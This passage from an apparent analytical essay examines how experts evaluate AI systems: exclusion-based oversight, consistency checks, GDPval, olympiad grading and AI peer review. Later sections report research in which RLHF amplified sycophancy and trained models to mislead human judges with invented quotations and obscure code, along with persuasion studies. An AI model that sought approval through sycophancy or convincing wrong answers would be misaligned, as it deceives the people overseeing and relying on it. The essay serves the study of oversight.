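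The same paper proposes that anyone building an answer key from the votes of disagreeing experts should report how accurate those experts could be at most. MT-Bench's human experts agreed with one another about 80% of the time, so their average accuracy can't be much above 90% and could be far lower.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Evaluators can learn more if they have some information about the correct answers, even if nobody can supply them. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* gets this information from specialists, such as a cardiologist who is confident that a patient's illness isn't heart disease.

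The method applies to multiple-choice questions in which each of the K options belongs to a different field. For each question, the evaluators pick one option at random and ask the specialist in its field whether it is the answer. The specialist either confirms the option or rules it out, and a ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong ones because the evaluators picked it at random.

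If the system's answer is correct, it never matches the excluded option. If its answer is wrong, it matches with probability 1/(K − 1). Let m be the share of these questions on which the system chose the excluded option. Then m is the system's error rate divided by K − 1, and

accuracy = 1 − (K − 1)m

With five options and m = 0.04, the estimated accuracy is 1 − 4 × 0.04, or 0.84. The paper's formula is (K − 1)q − (K − 2), where q is the share of questions on which the system avoided the excluded option. With K = 5 and q = 0.96, this is 4 × 0.96 − 3, which is also 0.84.

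An exclusion carries less information than a full answer. Evaluators need n × (1 + (K − 2)/accuracy) exclusions to match the precision of n full answers, or about 4.6 times as many in this example. With 500 exclusions, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for 500 full answers. Evaluators can also combine the two kinds of label, giving more weight to the more precise estimate.

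The option must be chosen at random. If specialists could choose which option to exclude, they might exclude the most obviously wrong one, which a good system would rarely pick. If that halved m to 0.02, the same system's estimated accuracy would rise to 0.92. Asking them to exclude the most tempting wrong option would bias the estimate downward.

The specialists' mistakes also matter, because the formula multiplies them by K − 1. If 2% of the exclusions rule out the correct answer, and the system's accuracy on those questions is also 0.84, the estimate falls from 0.84 to about 0.78. The system loses credit when it is right and the specialists are wrong, as it would with a faulty answer key.

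*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* shows that exclusions can be used to estimate accuracy, though the estimates are sometimes very noisy. On medical exam questions, three runs with 300 exclusions each gave an average accuracy of 92.67% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, compared with 92.66% from the full answer key. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, the exclusions gave 77.0% and the full key 78.0%, but the standard deviation between runs was 12.5 points. Combining exclusions with full answers reduced it to 1.6 points.

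The method did worst on a set of Japanese company reports with 16 possible industries. Exclusions alone gave an accuracy estimate of 10.8%, with an average estimated error of 16 points, while full answers gave 19.4%. With so many options, most exclusions provide very little information. On an extended set about six times as large, the estimates were 26.6% from exclusions and 21.7% from full answers.

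The researchers also used exclusions to guide a program that searches for better ways of prompting and combining AI models. On three benchmarks, the resulting systems outperformed hand-designed ones. However, the program could score candidates either by how often they avoided the excluded option or by the corrected accuracy formula, and the researchers report results for whichever scoring method worked better on each benchmark.

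No specialist took part in any of the experiments in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (ICLR 2026). A computer generated the exclusions from known answers, so every exclusion was correct and the random draw was perfect. The results can't show how often a real cardiologist would wrongly rule out heart disease, or what happens when a patient's condition falls between two fields. A trial with working specialists would be the natural next step.

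### Catching a system in a contradiction

Evaluators can also look for errors without a panel by comparing a system's answers with one another. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) use questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way. If a system gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although we can't tell which.

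Researchers tested the consistency of Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine far stronger than any human. Leela rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game, so the rating should stay the same. In 200,000 such positions, the rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, Leela put Black's chances at 0%.

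Letting Leela search eight times as many continuations cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Large failures were rare in random positions, but an algorithm that searched for them found up to nine times as many. A system that passes a random check may therefore still contradict itself in cases that a targeted search would find.

Leela's mistakes also show that a contradiction is weak evidence about whether a system outperforms humans. An amateur can see that Leela is wrong about one of two mirrored boards, but Leela would still beat that amateur and every grandmaster. To compare Leela's consistency with people's, someone would have to give people the same positions.

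For forecasting, the study used GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, both now several generations old. The probabilities that an event will and will not happen should add up to one. The sum was off by more than 0.2 on 10.9% of question pairs for GPT-4 and 52.6% for GPT-3.5-turbo. On a harder check based on Bayes' rule, GPT-4 had violations of that size in 58.8% of cases. In a separate check that used reworded questions, random variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the large violations.

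The bail experiment tested decisions that are hard to check even afterwards, because nobody can observe whether a jailed suspect would have reoffended. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo to decide on bail for 1,560 suspects, then changed each suspect's criminal record to make it clearly better or worse. In 78 cases, the model refused bail on the original record but granted it when the record was worse. We can tell that these decisions are inconsistent without knowing who deserved bail.

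The other 95% of cases are much harder to interpret. A model that refused bail to everyone would have passed the check every time.

### Whether consistent systems are more accurate

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) later examined whether consistency could be used to estimate accuracy before the outcomes are known. They measured a system's inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against its forecasts. They compared this measure with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is lower for better forecasters.

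More consistent systems were generally more accurate, but the correlation varied with the consistency check and the source of the questions. On questions from prediction markets, it was 0.92 for a check on conditional probabilities and 0.14 for a check on "A or B" questions. For the check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to one, it was 0.60 on the market questions and −0.36 on questions from news articles. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that part of the correlation arises because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate.

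Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found an even closer relationship between consistency and accuracy among 15 models that forecast stock returns. They asked each question in a separate session. One set of forecasts gave a 40% chance that a return would fall in one range and a 38% chance for the next range, but an 82% chance that it would fall in one or the other. The models' rankings by consistency and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.91.

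Consistency predicted the order of these models' accuracy well, but that result is less impressive because the models were almost equally accurate. Their Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, while their inconsistency varied by a factor of about 100. Some of the models may also have seen the outcomes in training, which could have improved their accuracy scores.

Even a strong correlation between consistency and accuracy may not hold once developers optimise for consistency. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that answers related questions and adjusts its answers to remove contradictions. This made it more consistent on the checks it used, but did not reliably improve its consistency on other checks or its accuracy. They note that a forecaster could pass several of the checks by answering 50% to every question.

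Fluri and colleagues had seen something similar when they prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. The rate of large violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on the check for opposites but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on the check for reworded questions.

Training can also improve a model's results on some consistency checks while worsening them on others. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), reinforcement learning reduced a small forecasting model's overall inconsistency by 15%, as measured by the trader's guaranteed profit, but increased its inconsistency between events and their opposites by 46%, which the overall figure doesn't show.

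These results are a reason for caution about choosing models by consistency alone. *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs* (2026) recommends using a measure of logical consistency to rank text-and-image models when no annotated answers exist. Such a ranking may be useful as a first filter, but relying on it means assuming that the link between consistency and accuracy found on tasks with known answers also holds on the new task, which no one can check without answers for that task.

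The simplest checks may already be too easy to separate good models from bad ones. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models scored very well on two of them. One tested whether a model gives bitcoin at least as high a chance of passing $200,000 as of passing $220,000. The other concerned mutually exclusive outcomes, such as different teams winning the same title.

Harder sets of questions still expose contradictions. Andrews and Sarkar found more inconsistency when they added questions that linked two stocks or several days, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) attributes such failures to people asking these systems each question separately. Nothing then keeps a system from giving one event a 40% chance and a second event a 50% chance, even when the second can't happen without the first.

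A developer might remove the contradictions by having the system consider related questions together, but the forecasts could still be wrong. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent.

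## What expert panels have found about AI systems

Consistency checks can reveal a system's errors, but claims that AI systems match professionals or win olympiad medals usually rest on experts' judgments of the work. The conclusions these judgments support depend on who the experts were, whether they knew which work came from an AI, how much they agreed, and what they compared the work with.

### Professional work in GDPval

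To build *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited people from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, to turn their own work into tasks. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the document, spreadsheet or other deliverable that the professional produced. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

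For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the professional's deliverable with an AI system's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The experts rated the work of the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of cases.

To blind the experts, the researchers removed model names from the files but left the style and content unchanged, and they acknowledge that experts may have recognised some of the models. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

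The 47.6% is also a measure of overall preference, not only accuracy. Claude did especially well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout. GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy, such as following instructions and calculating correctly, but Claude still scored higher overall. Prompting GPT-5 to check its formatting and its work more carefully raised its win rate by five percentage points.

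Experts judged Claude's work at least as good as one professional's in nearly half of the cases, on tasks with full instructions. In a separate experiment, GPT-5 did worse when prompts left out some of the context.

Patwardhan and colleagues found that pairs of experts who graded the same deliverable averaged 70.8% agreement, by a generous measure. They scored a verdict 1 if the expert preferred the model, 0 if the expert preferred the professional and 0.5 for a tie, then subtracted the absolute difference between the two experts' scores from 1. An expert who called a tie therefore half agreed with one who picked a winner. Experts who chose among the three verdicts at random would average 55.6% agreement.

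Judges agree by chance more often when one side usually wins. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons. If there were no ties, two experts who picked the professional 87.5% of the time without looking at the work would agree about 78% of the time. This may partly explain why measured agreement was highest for the weakest models, although the researchers attribute it to weak models' work being easier to tell apart from a professional's.

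Disagreement among graders also limits how high a score can go. Suppose one deliverable is always truly better and each expert independently picks it 82% of the time. Two experts would then agree about 70% of the time, close to the measured rate. A system better than the professional on every task would score 82%, and one worse on every task would score 18%. Grading errors would hardly change scores near 50%. GPT-4o scored below 18%, so real experts must make fewer mistakes when the gap in quality is wide.

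The researchers asked other experts to review the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. In 23% of these ratings, the second expert thought GPT-5's work was better. About 29% called it bad or catastrophic, including about 3% that called it catastrophic, a category for harmful errors such as a wrong diagnosis. Most of the rest called it usable but worse than the professional's. The 23% can't simply be added to GPT-5's score, because a second look at its wins would probably have reversed some of those too. In the headline score, a catastrophic loss counts the same as a narrow one.

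Later models have scored much higher. A blog post, AI Prompt Packs' *GPT-5.4 Matches Human Experts Across 44 Professional Occupations*, reports second-hand that GPT-5.4 scored 83%, again counting ties. If that figure is right, it is already about as high as any system could score under the assumptions above, so further improvement would be hard to detect unless the experts agreed more often.

Other recent results rank models against one another but don't measure how often any of them would beat a professional. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs a version of GDPval called GDPval-AA. Claude Opus 4.8 led it in early June 2026 with a rating of 1890. On a second version in July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 scored about the same.

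### Doctors and AI advice

Another test of an AI system is whether experts can still improve its answers. Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran this test for OpenAI's *HealthBench*, a set of 5,000 health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. They asked physicians to write the best reply they could, either unaided or starting from replies by AI models. The physicians improved the replies of models available in September 2024, but not those of April 2025 models.

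"Improved" here means that the reply scored higher when an AI model marked it against the criteria. The result supports the claim that physicians' edits had stopped adding anything that earns credit under the criteria. It doesn't show that the replies were correct, because a mistake that neither the editing physician nor the people who wrote the criteria recognised would have remained. Doctors also don't normally write long replies to chat messages, so the test is weak evidence of their skill with patients.

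*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring what happens to patients. It compared clinicians in Nairobi who had an AI tool that warned them of possible mistakes with clinicians who did not, across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. A panel of 108 physicians reviewed the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among the clinicians who had it.

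When the clinics followed up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most patients recover from common complaints anyway, so even a real reduction in errors might be hard to detect this way. The tool may also have improved the records more than the care, since it prompted clinicians while they were writing the notes that the panel later read.

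The study compared clinicians with and without the AI tool's help, so it supports a claim about the tool's value. It did not compare the AI's performance with the clinicians'.

### Olympiad proofs

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), school students write proofs for six problems, and graders award up to seven points for each. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced that their AI systems had scored 35 out of 42. Each system solved five problems and failed the sixth.

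OpenAI recruited three former IMO medallists, who marked each of its proofs independently and had to agree unanimously on the score. Google DeepMind submitted its proofs to the IMO's own coordinators, who graded them by the same criteria as the students' proofs. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind objected that OpenAI's panel did not have the official marking guidelines, and that losing a single point would have reduced its gold to a silver. He was right about the margin, because OpenAI's score of 35 was exactly the cutoff for gold.

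That makes OpenAI's medal less certain than Google DeepMind's, but it hardly affects the claim that OpenAI's system solved five problems. OpenAI published the proofs, so other mathematicians could look for gaps. It also matters less whether the graders knew an AI had written the proofs. A grader might be too lenient or too harsh, but has to point to a missing step to justify taking off a point.

Both results support the claim that the systems performed at the level of a gold medallist on one year's problems, but not that they beat the best humans, since five students scored 42.

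In 2026, companies themselves claimed perfect scores of 42 on the olympiad. A perfect score avoids the dispute about the gold cutoff, but a single gap in one proof would refute the claim. Published proofs and independent grading are therefore better evidence than a company's statement. Even a confirmed 42 would only match the best students, because it is the maximum score.

### Scientists rate human and AI reviewers

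In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to rate peer reviewers' criticisms of papers in their own fields. They divided the published referee reports on 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals into individual criticisms, and had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro review the same manuscripts. The scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms.

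The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct. They rated the significance of the correct ones, and for those that were at least marginally significant, they judged whether the evidence was sufficient. They also picked the best and worst human review of each paper. The rating sheets labelled the reviewers as human or AI, so the scientists knew which reviews were the AI's.

| Reviewer | Criticisms rated correct | Criticisms rated correct, significant and well supported |
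|---|---|---|
| Best-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often significant. Of the three models' leads over the best human in the last column, only GPT-5.2's is statistically significant.

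GPT-5.2's lead depends on measuring the share of criticisms that were good. The prompt told the AI reviewers to make at most five criticisms and leave out minor ones, while the human reviewers could list as many as they liked, including typos. This limit probably helped the AI reviewers on this measure, although Kim and colleagues describe it as a stricter standard for them. The scientists gave full marks 544 times to criticisms by the best-rated humans and 259 times to GPT-5.2's, so an author who wanted as many useful criticisms as possible would have done better with the human.

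The scientists' verdicts on each review as a whole were also less favourable to GPT-5.2 than the 60.0% figure. They judged that it matched or exceeded the best human in 48.6% of cases, and preferred the human in slightly more than half. The study supports the claim that a higher proportion of GPT-5.2's criticisms were useful than of the best referee's, in the opinion of scientists who knew which reviews GPT-5.2 wrote, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.2 is the better reviewer.

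About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms did not appear in any human review, and the scientists rated 81.8% of these correct. Using the human reviews as an answer key would have given the AI reviewers no credit for these criticisms.

### How 84.7% agreement can mean a kappa of 0.12

Two scientists independently rated the criticisms of 27 of the papers. They agreed on whether the criticism was correct for 84.7% of the 568 criticisms written by human reviewers. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only 0.12 by Cohen's kappa but 0.81 by Gwet's AC1.

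All three figures come from the same verdicts. Both scientists called 470 of the criticisms correct and 11 incorrect, and they disagreed about the other 87. On average, a scientist called about 90.4% of the criticisms correct and 9.6% incorrect.

Two judges who gave verdicts at random in those proportions would both say "correct" 81.7% of the time and both say "incorrect" 0.9% of the time, so they would agree 82.6% of the time. The scientists did only slightly better:

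kappa = (0.847 − 0.826) / (1 − 0.826) = 0.12

AC1 uses the same formula but estimates chance agreement as 2 × 0.904 × 0.096, or 17.4%. This estimate is highest, at 50%, when the two verdicts are equally common, and falls as one of them becomes dominant. The reasoning is that judges who nearly always give the same verdict are probably not guessing. The result is

AC1 = (0.847 − 0.174) / (1 − 0.174) = 0.81

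Kim and colleagues prefer AC1 because kappa can be very low when one verdict dominates, even if the judges nearly always agree. That is a fair reason to use AC1 to measure how often two scientists would give the same verdict, but AC1 is less useful for showing whether they can identify the same mistakes. When one scientist called a human reviewer's criticism incorrect, the other agreed only about one time in five (11 out of roughly 54).

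The scientists agreed much more about the AI reviewers' mistakes. On 340 AI criticisms, raw agreement was only slightly higher, at 87.6%, but kappa was 0.47. When one scientist called an AI criticism incorrect, the other agreed more than half the time. The AI reviewers' mistakes may have been more obvious, or knowing that the reviewer was an AI may have made both scientists suspicious of the same criticisms.

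A high rate of agreement can also make an AI judge look better than it is. Kim and colleagues had AI models rate the same criticisms and compared their correctness ratings with the first scientist's. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the first scientist 87.9% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the second scientist. But if the two scientists were about equally strict, a judge that called every criticism correct would have agreed with the first scientist about 89% of the time.

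### When experts reject the work

Unlike most of the cases so far, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports experts rejecting AI systems' work. Kirgis and colleagues took research questions from two unpublished papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave them to AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. When the researchers repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar.

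The original authors were well placed to find faults because they had worked on the same questions. If they rejected the work because of a bug or a comparison that didn't support its conclusion, anyone with the code and data could confirm the fault, and the rejection would be strong evidence that the work was flawed. Rejecting it because the agents had pursued an uninteresting line of research would be a matter of opinion. The original authors might also have favoured their own approach, as Manheim's grandmasters favoured their own moves.

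Experts also often disagree about whether to reject research by humans. Kim and colleagues cite experiments at NeurIPS in 2014 and 2021, in which two committees independently reviewed the same submissions. About half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. A single rejection is therefore weak evidence that a paper is worse than published human work.

Kirgis and colleagues' result supports the claim that these agents failed to satisfy the people who knew the two questions best. Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents would fail, and we can't tell from the verdicts alone how a human team would have done with the same brief and judges.

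### Checking the work and giving an opinion

The cases differ in how a disagreement between two experts could be resolved.

| Case | What the experts judged | How a disagreement could be resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad | A written proof | Find the step that fails, or show that none does |
| GDPval | A professional deliverable | Recheck the calculations, but ask more experts about layout and style |
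| HealthBench | What a good reply should contain | Check factual claims against medical evidence, but ask more physicians what matters most |
| Nairobi clinics | Records of patient visits | Follow up the patients, if the record contains enough to identify an error |
| Peer reviews | Criticisms of a paper | Look in the paper, but ask more scientists about significance |
| AI research agents | Research results | Rerun the experiments, but ask more researchers whether the work was worth doing |

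Most of the cases involve both kinds of judgment. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of air pollution in China for not correcting a known bias in its climate models. The scientist who rated this criticism replied that the paper describes the correction in lines 489–496, where anyone can see that Claude was wrong.

Even when work can be checked, the expert judging it has to be able to check it. One scientist approved several AI criticisms of a biology paper with variations on the comment "I am not an expert in this analysis procedure, but this critique seems reasonable." These verdicts count towards the models' correctness scores just as much as verdicts from scientists who had checked the criticisms.

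When there is no known answer to check a judgment against, its reliability depends more on the expert's experience. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from a company that builds evaluations out of expert judgment, cites a finding by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein that experts' intuitions are reliable when their field has regular patterns and they have had long practice with feedback. An accountant will probably hear about an error in a spreadsheet, but a peer reviewer may never learn whether a criticism was right.

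The scientists' most common complaint about the AI reviewers (54 comments) was that the reviewers ignored a field's accepted practices. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not giving enough detail to reproduce its analysis. The scientist agreed that the details were missing but called the criticism irrelevant, because CERN, the laboratory behind the experiment, keeps them internally and does not expect authors to share them. That is a good reason not to demand the details from these authors, but a reviewer who correctly points out that a field's accepted practice is a mistake will get the same complaint.

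## How an answer can persuade judges without being correct

Experts sometimes reject a correct criticism because it goes against their field's habits. They can also approve a wrong answer because it is fluent, confident or close to what they already believe. These mistakes matter more once developers use approval to decide which answers a system gives, because the answers then drift towards what judges like, correct or not.

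### Choosing the best-liked of 100 answers

Suppose an AI system writes 100 answers to the same question, a judge scores them all, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the sum of the answer's correctness and its appeal, meaning everything else the judge likes, such as clear prose or a confident tone. Correctness and appeal are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve).

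The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. If correctness and appeal each have a standard deviation of one point, their sum has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or 1.41 points, so the chosen answer scores about 3.55 points more than an average one. Correctness contributes to this gain in proportion to its share of the variance:

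share of the gain that is correctness = c² / (c² + a²)

Here c and a are the standard deviations of correctness and appeal in the judge's scores. When c and a are equal, the chosen answer gains about 1.77 points in both correctness and appeal, so choosing by approval works fairly well.

Now suppose the question is beyond the judge's expertise. The answers differ in correctness as much as before, but only a fifth of each difference shows up in the score, so c falls to 0.2 while a stays at 1. Correctness's share of the gain falls to 0.04 / 1.04, or about 4%. The chosen answer scores 2.56 points above average, and 2.46 of those points come from appeal.

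That answer is still more correct than average, but only by about half a standard deviation of true correctness, down from 1.77. The developer sees only the scores and could easily mistake a gain of 2.56 points for a large improvement in accuracy.

Making an answer more appealing can also make it less correct, for example if judges prefer answers that leave out awkward qualifications. With these spreads, if the correlation between correctness and appeal is below −0.2, the answer the judge likes best is on average less correct than one picked at random.

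Adding judges helps only if their tastes differ. When every judge likes the same style, the average of their scores contains just as much appeal as a single score does. When their tastes are unrelated, the appeal mostly cancels out. This table gives the share of the gain that is correctness when a developer averages several judges' scores:

| Number of judges | Same taste | Tastes with a correlation of 0.3 | Unrelated tastes |
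|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 10 | 4% | 10% | 29% |
| 100 | 4% | 12% | 80% |

Judges with the same taste would agree closely, as experts who learned from the same textbook do, but they would mostly be agreeing about style.

### From choosing answers to training a model

RLHF changes the model itself, but *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that it has much the same effect as choosing the best of many answers. Both methods make an unwanted behavior more common if it is over-represented among the highest-reward answers.

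They study *sycophancy*, which they define as endorsing a user's false belief. Developers usually train a model to earn more reward while penalising it for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the results to add up to one.

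Suppose a user is mistaken, the original model agrees with the user 20% of the time, and agreeing earns one point more reward than correcting the mistake. With β = 1, the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of about 2.7, so the model agrees 40% of the time. With β = 2 it agrees 65% of the time, and with β = 3, 83%. If the original model never agreed with this user, the odds would stay at zero. Consistent with this, Shapira and colleagues find that the effect disappears when a model is sure of its answer whatever the user believes.

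In their experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common, and the models' behaviour shifted in every configuration they considered. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its original level. They also cite a 2025 account in which OpenAI blamed worse behaviour in its models on giving too much weight to short-term feedback. The evidence they cite of sycophancy in leading systems is also from 2025, so it doesn't show how sycophantic 2026 models are.

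The best-of-100 model can only choose among answers that the system already writes, whereas training can make an answer common even if it was once too rare to turn up in 100 attempts. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models to persuade, and even small models became significantly more persuasive. Rewards also may not follow a bell curve. Shapira and colleagues point out that a few sycophantic answers with extremely high rewards can make strong training harmful even when weak training is not.

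### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Studies from 2023 found that people approve flawed answers that are assertive, long or sycophantic. In one of them, researchers trained a model on the votes that users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange gave to one another's answers, and the model began to write longer and worse answers. The same weakness may affect Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users compare two models' answers to their own question and vote for the better one. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) review this work in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* and note that such votes often come from anonymous, untrained users who may spend only a minute on the task.

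Wen and colleagues then tested whether RLHF makes a model's wrong answers more convincing. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, with the story in front of them. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. The researchers paid judges more for correct verdicts and did not tell them whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

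They trained small models using three rewards. For the reading task, one reward came from a model that imitated human verdicts on similar questions and another from a model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. In the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple ones.

| Task and reward | Judges' error rate, before → after training | Wrong answers approved, before → after training |
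|---|---|---|
| Reading, imitated verdicts | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. In the first row, the judges did worse than chance.

The trained reading model invented statistics and quotations that judges found more convincing than the original model's inventions, which were sometimes nonsense. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that judges could not easily read, so they relied on their own tests, which the code often passed. One of its programs passed every test the judge had written but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's attempt passed 58.3% of them, but judges could more easily see that it was wrong because its code was clearer.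 Models trained on true correctness as a control became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that faults in the training caused much of this. In the reading task, the reward models never saw the story, so they could not tell which answer was correct. The model in training saw only the opening of each story, which was not enough to answer the question in about 86–88% of cases. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time. The programming task had a milder version of the problem, because the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code.

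Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version of the reading experiment with a newer model, Llama 3.1, and gave the full story to both the model and its reward model. With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they used the new model with the old, shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell during training. They did not retest the other two versions or repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the improved model's remaining errors would have fooled more people.

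The best-of-100 model predicts both results. A reward model without access to the story can't reward correctness, so c is zero and all of the gain is appeal. With the story, it can reward many correct answers, so training makes answers more correct. I therefore wouldn't use the original figures to estimate how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. They are better evidence of what happens when a reward carries almost no information about correctness. Developers can fix that in a reading task by supplying the story, but they can't do the same for a question whose answer nobody knows how to check.

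### A paid quiz with honest and dishonest advisers

Wen and colleagues never asked their models to mislead anyone. In more recent experiments, researchers instruct AI systems to persuade and compare them with people doing the same task.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people a quiz of ten two-option questions. Some took it alone, while others chatted with an adviser, either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the adviser to argue for the correct or the incorrect answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human advisers earned money when quiz takers followed their advice. The quiz takers knew their adviser might be an AI and might not be helpful.

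| Adviser argued for | Quiz takers who followed Claude | Quiz takers who followed a person |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| The incorrect answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |

Claude was more persuasive than human advisers. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Claude's arguments raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for correct answers and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for incorrect ones. Human advisers changed accuracy by 7.8 points in each case.

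Claude's lead over the human advisers looks much larger for incorrect answers (10.3 points) than for correct ones (3.5 points), but part of the difference may be a ceiling effect. When 85% of people already follow the human adviser, an AI adviser has little room to do better.

Claude's advantage was also largest at the start, at about 13 points on the first question, and shrank by about one point with each further question. Most of the decline was on questions where Claude argued for the incorrect answer. Quiz takers followed Claude less often after they had stayed at least 80% confident in a correct answer that Claude argued against, and their compliance rate fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. They could catch Claude only because they already knew some of the answers, which a judge working beyond their expertise would not.

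In a follow-up, another model, DeepSeek v3, had a significant advantage over people for incorrect answers (34.7% against 28.2%), but not for correct answers or overall. This is weaker evidence than the Claude result because the human advisers came from the earlier experiment.

Claude wrote about 70 words per question, and the human advisers wrote about 14. Claude also used more words expressing total certainty, such as "completely", and this difference statistically accounted for some of its advantage. Its confident style may have helped, or these words may have accompanied something else in its messages that did.

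### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

The AI systems in later experiments were more persuasive than people who persuade for a living. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

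The human persuaders were members of the public, the winners of a persuasion tournament, 19 professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to research them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems still shifted attitudes 4.6 points more than the debaters did, 5.9 points more than the canvassers and 8.2 points more than the members of the public.

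Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. This raised the debaters' effect by one point, which was not statistically significant. Limiting the AI to messages about as long as the debaters' and making it wait about as long before replying did remove its lead. Without those limits, its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds.

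In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and human canvassers tried to get people to donate to Save the Children out of a £1 bonus. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, Claude increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence.

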